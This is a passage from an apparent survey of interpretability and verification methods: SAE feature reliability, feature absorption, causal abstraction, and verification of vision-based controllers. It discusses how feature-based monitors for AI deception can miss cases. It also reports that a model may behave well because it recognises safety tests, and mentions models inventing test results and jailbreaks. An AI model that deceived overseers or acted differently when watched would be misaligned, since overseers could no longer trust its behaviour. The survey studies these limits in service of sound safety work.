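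As with the block in the maze study, an engineer who knows the phrase can test for it separately by measuring the gap only on sequences that contain it. If she doesn't know the phrase, she needs evidence about what the SAE discards.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

A small remainder can contain all of a signal that a later layer uses. In the two-number example, the reconstruction (3, 4) captures 99% of the squared length of the original activation (3.4, 3.7). But if a later layer computes 0.8 times the first number minus 0.6 times the second, it gets 0.5 from the original activation and 0 from the reconstruction.

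Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, proves that two reconstructions can have the same error and the same number of active features but preserve different signals. Deshpande also trains SAEs on GPT-2 Small with an extra term that rewards keeping the activation's linear signals readable. These SAEs distorted the signals about 11% less than ordinary SAEs of equal reconstruction quality. The model's output on natural text was no worse on average with the new SAEs than with the ordinary ones, but this average hid worse results on a test of working out which person a sentence refers to.

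A component's share of the variance is also a poor guide to its importance. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) reviews an experiment that split the activation pattern for a concept into two parts, the smaller of which made up only 6% to 7% of the variance. Swapping the smaller part for the corresponding part of another concept put the second concept among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when the much larger part was swapped. The experiment did not test which part SAEs preserve.

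Engels and colleagues found a great deal of structure in the part of an activation that an SAE fails to reconstruct, so a reviewer cannot safely ignore it as random noise. In SAEs for three models, a linear formula applied to the original activation predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in this remainder. Larger and smaller SAEs mostly had high error on the same tokens. In the middle layers the researchers studied, the part of the remainder that the formula could not predict stayed about the same size as the SAEs grew, which suggests that larger SAEs alone will not remove it. Both the predictable and unpredictable parts increased the model's loss in proportion to their size.

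Some of the structure probably consists of features the SAE could have learned. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) trained SAEs only on clinical text and found that they left a smaller remainder than general-purpose SAEs, and that less of it was linearly predictable. Rare features are especially likely to be missing. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of the four types of SAE recovered only 7% to 9% of the features and the best recovered 43%, nearly all of them among the most common. More training would not necessarily help, since *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) shows mathematically that an SAE can be at a stable optimum while a feature remains entirely in the remainder.

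Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether SAE reconstructions preserve safety-relevant information. They trained *linear probes*, which are weighted sums of an activation's numbers, to detect harmful requests disguised by jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). Probes trained on the full activations worked almost perfectly, even on new kinds of jailbreak. Probes trained on the reconstructions did significantly worse on the new kinds, which suggests that the SAEs had discarded relevant information.

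*Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), by contrast, found that SAE features largely preserved the signals that lie detectors needed. It compared detectors that used the full activations of Gemma-2-27B with detectors that used SAE features from the same layer, and the features gave no clear overall improvement. The comparison covered only one layer, and the Llama results show how much the choice of layer can matter.

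## Whether sparse autoencoder features describe the model's own computation

Suppose a reviewer finds an SAE feature that she labels "deception". The feature is off while a language model answers a question, so she concludes that the model is not deceiving anyone. Besides a faithful reconstruction of the model's activations, her inference requires three things of the feature. It has to be reproducible, because otherwise a second SAE might lead her to the opposite conclusion. It has to switch on whenever the model deceives. It also has to play a part in how the model produces deceptive answers, or the model could go on deceiving while the feature stays off. Many features are reproducible, but there is strong evidence that features do not reliably switch on whenever their labels apply, and they can pass the usual tests for a causal role without having one.

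### Features that recur across training runs

Researchers can train two SAEs on the same activations from different random starting weights and check whether the same features appear. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, did this for Pythia-160M, a small open model, with 32,768 features in each SAE. They paired features across the two SAEs to make the pairs as similar as possible, measuring similarity by the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in the encoder and the decoder, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in both.

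Paulo and Belrose found that separately trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) learn partly different features. In one comparison, the SAEs shared only 42% of their features. SAEs with 131,072 features trained on Llama-3-8B shared 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the other eight.

Some of the unshared features still had convincing labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and this description predicted its activity well. The feature matched to it in the second SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with it and responded to something else. A good label therefore does not show that the same feature would appear in another training run.

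Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more favorable results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and counted how often each feature reappeared in the other 95. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. Removing stable features harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features often responded to surface patterns such as word fragments.

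The individual directions of the unstable features changed from run to run, but together the features occupied much the same part of the activation space. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect with artificial data built from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, but the features they learned for the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. In another test, SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights had few stable features, although many of the features still received high interpretability scores. Measuring stability can therefore provide information about the trained model that labels alone may not.

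The reviewer could monitor a whole reproducible subspace instead of one feature, but the subspace has no label such as "deception". She also can't assume that unstable features are unimportant for safety. Gerasimov and colleagues measured importance by average effects on ordinary text, and rare behavior barely affects those averages. The unstable features were active on only 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones.

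Good reconstruction also doesn't show that features are reproducible. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, October 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with one trained on 500 million. For one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, even 5 million tokens gave reconstructions nearly as useful to the model as those of the full SAE, but only 2% of the resulting features closely matched the full SAE's features. The share rose to 17% with 25 million tokens and 29% with 50 million.

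Training many SAEs to check one feature takes a lot of compute. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) tried to predict from a single training run whether a feature would reappear in others. They trained three SAEs on Pythia-70M at each of three sparsity levels and called a feature stable if it reappeared in both other runs. After a billion training tokens, about 64% of features were stable when the SAE kept 64 features per token, 56% when it kept 128, and almost none when it kept 256.

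The best single predictor of stability was *neighbor crowding*, the average cosine between a feature and its ten nearest neighbors in the same dictionary. When a stable feature was compared with an unstable one, the stable feature was more crowded 82% of the time at the first sparsity level. Combining crowding with five other statistics identified the stable feature 87% of the time. Lim and colleagues had expected isolated features to be more stable than crowded ones.

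A crowded feature might have more nearby directions to match by accident. Lim and colleagues tested this by comparing when the matched features were active. The median correlation was 0.90 for the best match and at most 0.03 for the second best, so the matches were mostly genuine. A predictor trained on Pythia-70M ranked GPT-2's features correctly 77% of the time after the researchers rescaled the statistics for GPT-2, but only 41% of the time without rescaling, which is worse than chance. The researchers excluded from these tests any features that reappeared in only one of the two other runs, which are presumably the hardest to classify. A reviewer could use crowding to choose which features to examine, but would still need more training runs to confirm any one of them.

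### Splitting and absorption

A feature can appear in every run and still be off when its concept is present. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) studied the first letter of a word, a concept for which the right answer is never in doubt. One feature for Gemma-2-2B seemed to mean "starts with S" and was active on most words that do, but it was off for the word "short".

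A different feature, which responded to variants of "short", supplied the missing information. Its direction had a cosine of 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of the main feature's, but the feature activated about five times as strongly. Switching it off sharply reduced the model's preference for the correct letter. When the researchers first removed the "starts with S" component from its direction, switching the feature off had no significant effect. Chanin and colleagues call this *feature absorption*, because the specific feature has absorbed part of the general one.

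The sparsity penalty in SAE training encourages absorption. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are perpendicular directions of length 1, and the activation for the word "short" is their sum. Two separate features reconstruct it with scores of 1 each, for a total of 2. A single feature pointing halfway between them reconstructs it equally well with a score of √2, or about 1.41. The penalty is therefore lower with the merged feature, provided the general "starts with S" feature stays off for this word. Training has a similar effect in SAEs that limit the number of active features, since one feature replaces two.

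Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had published. Changing the dictionary's size or sparsity did not eliminate it, and Ghosh and colleagues found that more training data did not consistently reduce it.

Deception also has specific forms, such as inventing test results or hiding a conflict of interest. If an SAE has a feature for invented test results, that feature could absorb the general "deception" feature, which would then be off whenever the model invents a result. A milder problem is *feature splitting*, where several features divide a concept between them. One SAE had one feature for words starting with a capital "L" and another for words starting with a lowercase "l". The reviewer can deal with splitting if she can find all the features for a concept and monitor them.

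Suppose a model deceives in 1% of its answers, and a deception feature is active in 80% of deceptive answers and 1% of honest ones. When the feature is off, the probability of deception falls from 1% to about 0.2%. This is useful evidence, but estimating the 80% requires examples that someone has already identified as deceptive. If absorption causes the misses, they will be concentrated in particular kinds of deception, which the feature may miss every time.

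Chanin and colleagues used labeled examples to train a linear probe to detect each first letter, then compared each probe with the most similar SAE feature. No SAE matched the probes' average accuracy. An SAE's advantage is that it can reveal concepts nobody thought to label, but once a reviewer has chosen a concept and collected examples, a probe is often the better detector.

### Comparisons with random features

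Researchers usually judge SAE features by how well people or language models can describe them, how well they identify a concept, and whether editing them changes the model's output in the intended way. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested whether partly random SAEs could do as well as fully trained ones. On Gemma-2-2B, the researchers trained one SAE with its decoder directions frozen at their random starting values and another with its encoder directions frozen in the same way. In a third, the decoder directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values.

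To measure interpretability, one language model described each feature and another used the description to predict which texts would activate it. The predictions were 90% accurate for a fully trained SAE and 88% accurate for the third random version. Using a single feature to identify a concept, such as a profession or a programming language, was 70% accurate with both the fully trained SAE and the one with a fixed random decoder. These SAEs had 73,728 features each, so almost any common concept would match some of them by chance.

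Training made a clearer difference in other tests. A fully trained SAE reproduced 85% of the variance in the activations, compared with 58% and 60% for the versions with a fixed decoder or encoder. It also scored between 0.72 and 0.74 on editing facts, compared with about 0.6 for the two fixed versions. An example of such an edit is making the model place Paris in Japan without changing which language it associates with the city.

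The third version performed much better, explaining 79% of the variance and reaching an editing score of up to 0.78. However, it is not a purely random baseline, because a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a learned direction perpendicular to that starting point. The researchers describe their results as a criticism of the metrics rather than of SAEs in general. When they made all the features in their artificial activations equally common, the best type of SAE recovered 99.9% of those features.

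### False discoveries

If a reviewer searches tens of thousands of features for ones that correlate with deception, she will find some by luck. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, adapts a statistical method that limits such false discoveries. It works as follows:

1. For each feature, create an artificial copy, called a *knockoff*, that correlates with the other features in the same way but contains no further information about the label.
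2. Train a classifier that can use both the features and their knockoffs. Let *W* be the size of the weight on a feature minus the size of the weight on its knockoff.
3. Select the features with *W* ≥ *t*, where *t* is the smallest threshold that satisfies

(1 + number of features with *W* ≤ −*t*) / (number of features with *W* ≥ *t*) ≤ 0.1

A useless feature is equally likely to score above or below its knockoff. The number of features that score at least *t* below their knockoffs therefore estimates how many useless features score at least *t* above theirs.

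Enkhbayar applied this to the 512 most active features of an SAE for Pythia-70M, using movie reviews labeled positive or negative. The method selected 129 features, so the inequality implies that at most 11 features lost to their knockoffs by the threshold amount. If the assumptions are correct, the expected share of false discoveries is at most 10%, although the share in any one selection could be higher.

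The guarantee requires knockoffs drawn from the right distribution. Enkhbayar used a Gaussian approximation, which fits SAE scores poorly because they are never negative and often exactly zero. The method also doesn't limit how many relevant features the reviewer misses, only how many irrelevant ones she selects. If she misses a deception feature, "all the deception features are off" could be misleading. Enkhbayar interprets the 383 unselected features as carrying no relevant signal, but the method can also fail to select relevant features.

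### From correlation to effect

Even a genuine correlation doesn't show that the model uses a feature. Suppose two numbers in an activation are equal on every recorded prompt. The output could depend on either one, and the recordings would look the same. An engineer can distinguish the two cases by changing only the first number, which changes the output only if the output depends on that number.

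Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove a general version of this point in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* If an intervention moves the activation in a direction that never varied in the recordings, no score computed from the recordings alone can determine the size or even the sign of the intervention's effect without further assumptions about how the model responds.

In one example from Guo and colleagues, Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" and gives "Turkish" a probability of 35%. Switching off the feature that a discovery method ranked first hardly changed this probability, but switching off the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 40%. They picked this example afterwards to illustrate the problem, but their larger experiments on four pairs of models and SAEs gave similar results. In cases where switching off a single feature had some effect, a linear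 probe predicted the sign of the effect correctly only 17% to 35% of the time. Predictions from the model's gradient, which measures how the output responds to a tiny change in the activation, had the right sign 91% to 97% of the time.

The reviewer can estimate whether her feature affects the output by computing a gradient, which takes only one backward pass through the model per prompt. An effect would not show that the model uses the feature to represent deception, because a feature could change the output when someone edits it yet have a different role in normal operation. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a scale that runs from the presence of information in an activation to an explanation of the network's computation. They place a successful probe near the bottom, while claims near the top require intervening and measuring the resulting behavior.

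### An interchange intervention on three numbers

Causal abstraction is a formal test of whether an algorithm describes a network's computation. According to *Causal Abstraction*, it does if matching changes to the internal values of the algorithm and the network lead to matching outputs. Researchers usually test this with interchange interventions, which copy an internal value from one run into another.

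An algorithm can add three numbers in two steps, first computing *S* = *x* + *y* and then outputting *S* + *z*. For the inputs 1, 2 and 3, *S* is 3 and the output is 6. For the inputs 4, 5 and 7, *S* is 9 and the output is 16. If we copy *S* from the second run into the first, the algorithm outputs 9 + 3 = 12. A network that works the same way must also output 12 when we copy the activations that represent *S* from the second run into the first.

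The table shows three networks with two hidden neurons each. Networks A and B output the sum of their neurons, and network C outputs its first neuron. All three always add correctly, so ordinary tests cannot distinguish them.

| Network | Hidden neurons | First run | Second run | First run after copying the first neuron | New output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | *x* + *y*, *z* | 3, 3 | 9, 7 | 9, 3 | 12 |
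| B | *x*, *y* + *z* | 1, 5 | 4, 12 | 4, 5 | 9 |
| C | *x* + *y* + *z*, *x* + *y* − *z* | 6, 0 | 16, 2 | 16, 0 | 16 |

Network A passes, and it would pass for any pair of inputs. Network B fails because it adds *y* and *z* first. No other way of reading its neurons would make it pass, because they don't determine *x* + *y*. The inputs 1, 2, 3 and 1, 3, 2 give the same hidden values but different values of *S*.

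Network C also fails, but only if we copy single neurons. Concepts in real networks rarely correspond to single neurons, so researchers first transform the activation with an *alignment map*, copy part of the result, and then transform it back. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) stresses that whether a network implements an algorithm always depends on the chosen alignment. Distributed alignment search finds an alignment by training a rotation.

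For network C, a rotation by 45 degrees works. Up to scaling, the new coordinates are half the sum of the two neurons (*x* + *y*) and half their difference (*z*). We copy the first coordinate, 9, and keep the second, 3. Rotating back gives neuron values of 12 and 6, so the network outputs 12. It passes for every pair of inputs.

However, network C computes *x* + *y* + *z* in one step, not two, and its second neuron has no effect on the output. The intervention succeeds only because the map uses information from the second neuron to calculate how much to change the first.

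### Maps that can match any algorithm

More flexible maps make the problem much worse. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that the test becomes trivial if any invertible map is allowed. For any network that performs a task and any algorithm for that task, some map makes the two match perfectly on interventions that use values from actual runs. Their proof assumes that there are countably many inputs, every layer retains all information about the input, every output is reachable from every layer, and the network is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in order.

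These assumptions let the map carry out the algorithm itself. Each activation identifies the input exactly, so the map can calculate any intermediate value from it, including values the network never calculates. After the copying step, the map can return an activation that leads to the output the algorithm requires, because every output is reachable.

Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps. In one task, a short text introduces two people, one of whom gives something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. The proposed algorithm first determines the order in which the names appear and then picks one of them. A flexible map matched this algorithm perfectly to Pythia models with random weights and, less accurately, to trained models with 31 million and 70 million parameters, which never learned the task. A Pythia model with 410 million parameters began to learn the task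 only around training step 3,000, but the most complex map achieved a nearly perfect match at every step, including before training.

The theorem does not guarantee that anyone can learn the map from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. In a smaller experiment, one of three algorithms stayed at about 50% accuracy even with a flexible map, apparently because the map was still not powerful enough. But the researchers measured accuracy on held-out examples, so testing on new examples of the same kind does not necessarily reveal when the map itself is performing the computation.

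An alignment map is therefore another learned abstraction. If a "deception" variable passes the interchange test, the result is evidence about the network and the map together, so a reviewer needs a reason to believe the map isn't responsible for it. She can control for this by training the same kind of map on a network with random weights. If the variable passes there too, the original result is weak evidence about the trained model.

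### What a restricted map assumes

The usual remedy is to allow only simple maps, such as rotations. This assumes that networks represent concepts as directions or flat subspaces, which researchers call the *linear representation hypothesis*. SAEs rely on a similar assumption, because each feature contributes along a single direction. But there is growing evidence that networks represent some concepts nonlinearly, and a simple map could miss those. A more flexible map may suggest computations that the network doesn't perform, and no accepted principle determines how flexible a map should be. Sutter and colleagues refer to this dilemma in their paper's title.

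In *Parasite Features*, a follow-up from November 2026, Sutter, Yao and colleagues show that even restricted maps can appear to reveal computations that a model doesn't perform. They consider two unrelated directions in a model's activations. One separates inputs into two groups by some property, and moving the activation along the other changes the output. A linear map can join the two directions into what they call a *parasite feature*, so that copying the property appears to control the output. They prove that such a map exists if the two groups are far enough apart along the first direction and tightly enough clustered, relative to the move needed along the second. A similar theorem with stricter conditions covers rotations.

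To demonstrate this, they looked for a rule that no competent English speaker follows, in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. Their map was only slightly more flexible than a rotation. It rotated the activation and then applied a linear transformation to two of its coordinates. With this map, copying the subject's gender from one sentence to another strongly affected whether the language model Pythia-1B preferred "is" or "are".

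Unlike that rule, their second case is a plausible hypothesis about addition. To compute 27 + 64 = 91, a model might store whether the last digits produce a carry. If it does, copying "no carry" from 18 + 11 into this sum should change the answer to 81. Using the same kind of map, the researchers found a variable in Llama-3.1-8B that behaved this way. But when they removed the two dimensions the map used, the model's accuracy on two-digit sums fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing two random dimensions left it at 99.1%. The model could therefore add almost as well without the variable, even though changing the variable could change the answer. In another test, the researchers used the same carry signal to change answers by amounts other than 10.

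Removal is also an inconclusive check, because models can sometimes compensate for a missing part. Sutter and colleagues therefore also mapped how the output changed as they moved the activation around the two dimensions. For both parasite features, the direction that separated the inputs was perpendicular to the direction that changed the output. For ordinary agreement between a singular or plural subject and its verb, the two directions could be aligned. Perpendicular directions can cast doubt on a feature, but the researchers do not treat them as the only sign of a parasite. They also suggest, but did not test, that an SAE could combine two unrelated directions into one feature.

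### Features in a published safety assessment

Developers have used SAE features in safety assessments, though not necessarily in the way the reviewer proposes. One example is in Anthropic's September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a report on the model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's researchers were concerned that the model might behave well in safety tests partly because it recognized them as tests. They compared feature activity at earlier and later stages of training, on prompts designed to provoke misbehavior, and found that features related to fake or suspicious content had become more active.

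The researchers then suppressed internal representations of this kind while the model ran, using random features for comparison. In some tests, the model misbehaved more often when they did so. The features helped identify a possible weakness in the behavioral tests, and the interventions gave evidence that the representations affected behavior. A feature didn't need to be active every time the model recognized a test, because the researchers did not treat an inactive feature as evidence of safety. However, they could suppress only the representations they had found, so the experiment does not show how the model would behave if it had no way of recognizing a test.

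## How errors combine when several learned parts are chained

A camera-guided robot may use one network to read images and another to choose actions, and a verifier may add a third to stand in for the camera. A guarantee about one of these parts is useful only if it is in a form that the verifier can use in the argument about the next part.

The camera is the hardest part to handle. To prove that an aircraft stays on a runway, a verifier has to cover every image the camera could produce, but nobody can specify which grids of pixels are pictures of a runway. If the verifier allows every grid, it will find failures on images of pure noise. Researchers therefore replace the camera with something simpler.

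### An image generator in place of the camera

*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) studies a simulated aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s. From a wing camera image, a network estimates the aircraft's distance from the center line and its heading error, the angle between its heading and the runway. A fixed formula turns these estimates into a steering angle.

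They collected 10,000 images from a flight simulator, reduced each to 8 by 16 gray pixels, and trained a *generative adversarial network* (GAN) on them. In a GAN, a generator learns to produce images that a second network cannot distinguish from the training images. This generator takes the aircraft's position and heading, plus two inputs that account for other differences between images, such as whether a dash of the center line is in view.

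Feeding the generator's images to the controller creates a single network with four inputs instead of 128. Katz and colleagues divided the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell, they computed the range of steering angles that any generated image could cause, then used that range to find which cells the aircraft could reach next. When the aircraft started on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees, the set of reachable cells shrank to a small region near the center line within 16 seconds and stayed there. The verifier could not rule out that the aircraft would leave the runway from cells near the edge where it pointed outward.

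This result holds for every image the generator can produce, but the camera may produce others. To estimate how much the generator misses, Katz and colleagues calculated how far each training image was from the closest image the generator could make. This exposed a weaker generator that left out parts of the center line. However, the measure is a test score on images from 200 m of one runway, and it does not limit how differently the controller might steer on a real image that the generator only approximates.

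The chain also had another learned part. The original GAN was too complex for the verification tool, so the verified generator was a smaller network trained to copy it, as Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) note in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*.

Cai and colleagues introduced a harder test, in which a simulated car must brake before it reaches an obstacle. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) improved both the verifier and the generator. A GAN's extra inputs have no clear meaning, so when a proof covers a range of them, an engineer can't tell which weather it covers. The new generator uses physical quantities such as lighting instead. The table shows the results for 10,000 cells of starting distances and speeds.

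| Image generator | Verifier | Proved safe | Failure found | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grayscale GAN | Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
| Grayscale GAN | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
| Color, physical inputs | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

The result in the second row took 1,043 hours to compute on a high-end graphics processor. Nearly all the unresolved cells in the third row were ones the verifier had not yet analyzed. For the color test, Akinwande and colleagues also replaced part of the car's perception network with a simpler design that is easier to verify but estimates distance less accurately. Their generator reproduced unseen images much better than the GANs did, but they acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects it to the camera. The images came from a simulator.

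*Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) drops the extra inputs, so each state has exactly one image. This removes unrealistic variation that can prevent a proof. Akinwande and colleagues object that a deterministic model also removes real variation. The objection matters for deployment, because a proof about a road at noon doesn't cover the same road at dusk.

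Images can also be modeled without a trained generator. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) splits a scene into objects and calculates how each one's appearance can change, which gives upper and lower limits for every pixel. The reachable sets computed from these limits are sound if the real scene consists of those objects and changes in the ways modeled. The tests used simple simulated tasks, such as balancing a pole.

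### A table of perception errors

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, replaced both the camera and the network that reads its images. They studied TaxiNet, a network in an experimental Boeing system that guides aircraft along taxiways. They divided the aircraft's position into five bands and its heading into three, then counted TaxiNet's outputs on 11,108 images. The outputs were in the correct position band for 62% of the images and the correct heading band for 70%.

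These counts become probabilities in a table. When the aircraft pointed straight ahead, for example, TaxiNet classified the heading correctly in 67.5% of images, as "left" in 30.4% and as "right" in 2.1%. A model checker combines the table with simple models of the aircraft and its controller to calculate the probability of leaving the taxiway within a given number of steps. For 30 steps this took less than 0.1 seconds, and the calculation time doesn't depend on the size of the network.

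The calculated probability applies to a system that draws a new error from the table at every step. Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that the images are independent, representative samples and that conditions do not change. They also calculated confidence intervals to account for the limited number of images, but their tool could not handle more than four steps within two hours.

Even for four steps, the analysis had to leave out every type of mistake that did not occur in the data. For instance, TaxiNet classified none of the 398 images taken far to the left of the center line as "right of center", but this is consistent with an error rate of up to 0.75% at 95% confidence. In the one case where intervals could be calculated both with and without such mistakes, the two differed little.

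*Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) warns that such a table, like other fitted models, may underestimate the real errors. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) builds a separate table for each environmental condition and gives a proof rule that bounds the probability of error however the conditions alternate. With tables for sun and rain, the rule could cover a drive through both, but not a drive that also includes snow.

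### A property detector and a region of activations

In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019), Cheng, Huang and colleagues examined an Audi network that takes a camera image and outputs the next point a car should drive to. They wanted to prove that it never steers the car far to the left when the road bends to the right. Nobody can define "bends to the right" in terms of pixels, so they trained a detector for it on labeled images.

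The detector reads the activations of a layer near the network's output, so the verifier can ignore the camera and all earlier layers. It checks whether any activation in that layer would make the detector output "bends to the right" while the network steers far left. To exclude unrealistic activations, Cheng and colleagues allowed only a region around those seen in training, bounded by the highest and lowest value of each neuron and, in some cases, of the difference between neighboring neurons. A monitor has to warn when an activation leaves this region while the car is driving.

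Under these conditions, they proved that the network never steers far left on a right bend. They could not prove that it never steers straight ahead on one, and suspected a flaw in the network itself.

The proof covers an image only if the detector recognizes the bend and the activation stays inside the region. Cheng and colleagues define γ as the probability that an image shows a right bend that the detector misses, and they state the guarantee with probability 1 − γ. The guarantee can sound stronger than it is. If 5% of images show a right bend and the detector misses a tenth of those, γ is 0.5% and the guarantee has probability 99.5%, but the proof leaves out a tenth of the right bends.

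For traffic in adjacent lanes, the detector did little better than chance. The researchers' explanation is that, by the last layers, a network has usually discarded information unrelated to its output. A verifier that analyzes only those layers then cannot prove anything that depends on that traffic.

### From an average error to a worst case

Suppose that a network's position estimates have an expected error of 0.01, and that a safety proof tolerates errors of up to 0.1 at every state. The tenfold margin looks comfortable. But for an error that is never negative, all that follows from the average is Markov's inequality:

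probability that the error exceeds *t* ≤ (expected error)/*t*

For *t* = 0.1, at most 0.01/0.1 = 10% of images can have an error above *t*. This limit cannot be lowered without more information, because an average error of 0.01 could come from errors slightly above 0.1 on almost 10% of images and zero on the rest. The proof needs a bound that holds at every state, so one that holds 90% of the time is not enough. After a single larger error, the robot may be in a state that the proof does not cover.

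An engineer can use the average error to limit the worst error if she knows how quickly the error can change. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly over a box with sides of length 1, and the error never changes by more than the largest change in any single input. A peak in the error must slope down gradually, which raises the average. With *d* inputs and a peak of height *h*, where *h* is at most 1, the average is at least *h*^(*d*+1)/(*d*+1). An average of 0.01 therefore limits the worst error to 0.14 for one input and 0.73 for seven. For 128 inputs, the number of pixels in the taxiing images, the limit is about 1. The error cannot vary by more than 1 across the box anyway, so measuring the average adds almost no information about the worst error.

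Going the other way is easy, since a worst-case bound on the error also limits the average under any distribution on the same region.

### Failure rates over many frames

Probabilities of failure also accumulate over time. Suppose a perception network makes an unacceptable error in 1% of frames. The braking system described above acts 20 times per second, so 100 frames last five seconds. The probability of at least one failure is no higher than the sum of the individual probabilities (the *union bound*). Over 100 frames that sum is 100%, so the bound guarantees nothing.

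If each frame has a 1% chance of error, the share of 100-frame runs without errors still depends on how the errors are distributed across runs. If the errors are independent, a run has no errors with probability 0.99^100, or about 0.37. In the worst case, every run has exactly one bad frame at a random moment, and no run is free of errors. If all the errors occur in the 1% of runs that take place in fog, 99% of runs have none.

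An engineer could keep the total error rate for 100 frames below 5% by demanding a rate of at most 0.05% per frame. Conformal calibration requires at least 1,999 held-out examples for that rate. Keeping the same total for a ten-minute drive of 12,000 frames would require almost 240,000.

### Calibrating on whole runs

Calibrating on a single score for each recorded run, such as its largest error, is usually better. The guarantee then covers all frames of a new run at once, regardless of how its errors depend on each other. For a 5% failure rate, 19 runs are enough for a finite threshold, though more runs make it more precise.

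In *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) refined this idea for a simulated car that has to climb a hill. A network estimates the car's position from blurred images, with larger errors in some places than in others. A single error limit for the whole track would be too loose in most places, so they divided the track into regions and calibrated a separate limit for each.

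They then applied the union bound to at most seven regions instead of 90 time steps. They had 1,500 calibration runs, and dividing the 5% equally among 90 steps would have required at least 1,799 to get any finite limit.

With seven regions, the widths of the reachable sets added up to 4.36 over the 90 steps, compared with 5.51 for the best version of an earlier method that varies the limit over time. The perception error stayed within the limits in 95.2% of 2,000 new runs. However, verification took 256 hours, compared with 48 for the earlier method, because the verifier had to follow separate branches whenever the reachable set crossed into several regions.

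### Interfaces between guarantees

Geng and colleagues also prove that their statistical limit can be used in a worst-case analysis. With probability at least 95%, the perception error stays within the limit throughout a run. The verifier assumes the error stays within this limit and uses known equations of motion to compute every position the car could reach. Because this computation covers every error the limit allows, the probability that the real car stays within the computed set is also at least 95%.

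*State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2025), an earlier version of this work, calls such a limit an "interface" between perception and verification. If an argument needs several such statements, the probability that at least one fails is at most the sum of their failure probabilities. If three statements fail in at most 5%, 2% and 1% of runs, all three hold in at least 92% of runs. Each statement must refer to whole runs under the same conditions.

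An engineer can also derive the interface from what the rest of the system needs. In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) analyze an aircraft guidance system without its perception network and compute the weakest assumption about the network's outputs that keeps the system safe. Such an assumption can cover sequences of outputs, so it might permit one wrong reading but not three in a row. This is less demanding than requiring every frame to be right.

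Controlling a system from pixels takes a longer chain of learned parts when its equations of motion are unknown. In *Pixels to Proofs*, Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) train an encoder, a model that predicts the next latent, and a classifier that judges whether a latent is safe. They use conformal calibration to bound the prediction error at each step. For an overall failure probability of δ over *T* steps, they allow δ/*T* per step. The controller then searches for a plan where the classifier accepts every latent possible within these error bounds. The table shows the percentage of trials without a safety violation, with 35 trials per task for their method.

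| Task | With error margins | Same planner without margins | Nakamura and colleagues' filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a jointed arm | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Carrying a cube below a height limit | 94% | 31% | 0% |
| Moving a rope around an obstacle | 100% | 69% | 37% |

The margins helped on the last two tasks, but 35 trials without a violation are still consistent with a violation rate of up to 8% at 95% confidence.

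Nath and colleagues prove that the latent stays within the predicted set throughout the plan with probability at least 1 − δ, assuming that errors during control are exchangeable with those in the calibration data and that a linear approximation describes how the latent departs from the plan. The theorem does not bound the probability of a physical accident. They calibrate the classifier separately, on images of violations, which limits how often it accepts a randomly drawn violation. However, the planner searches for states that the classifier accepts, which may include violations it wrongly accepts.

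### Checking assumptions at runtime

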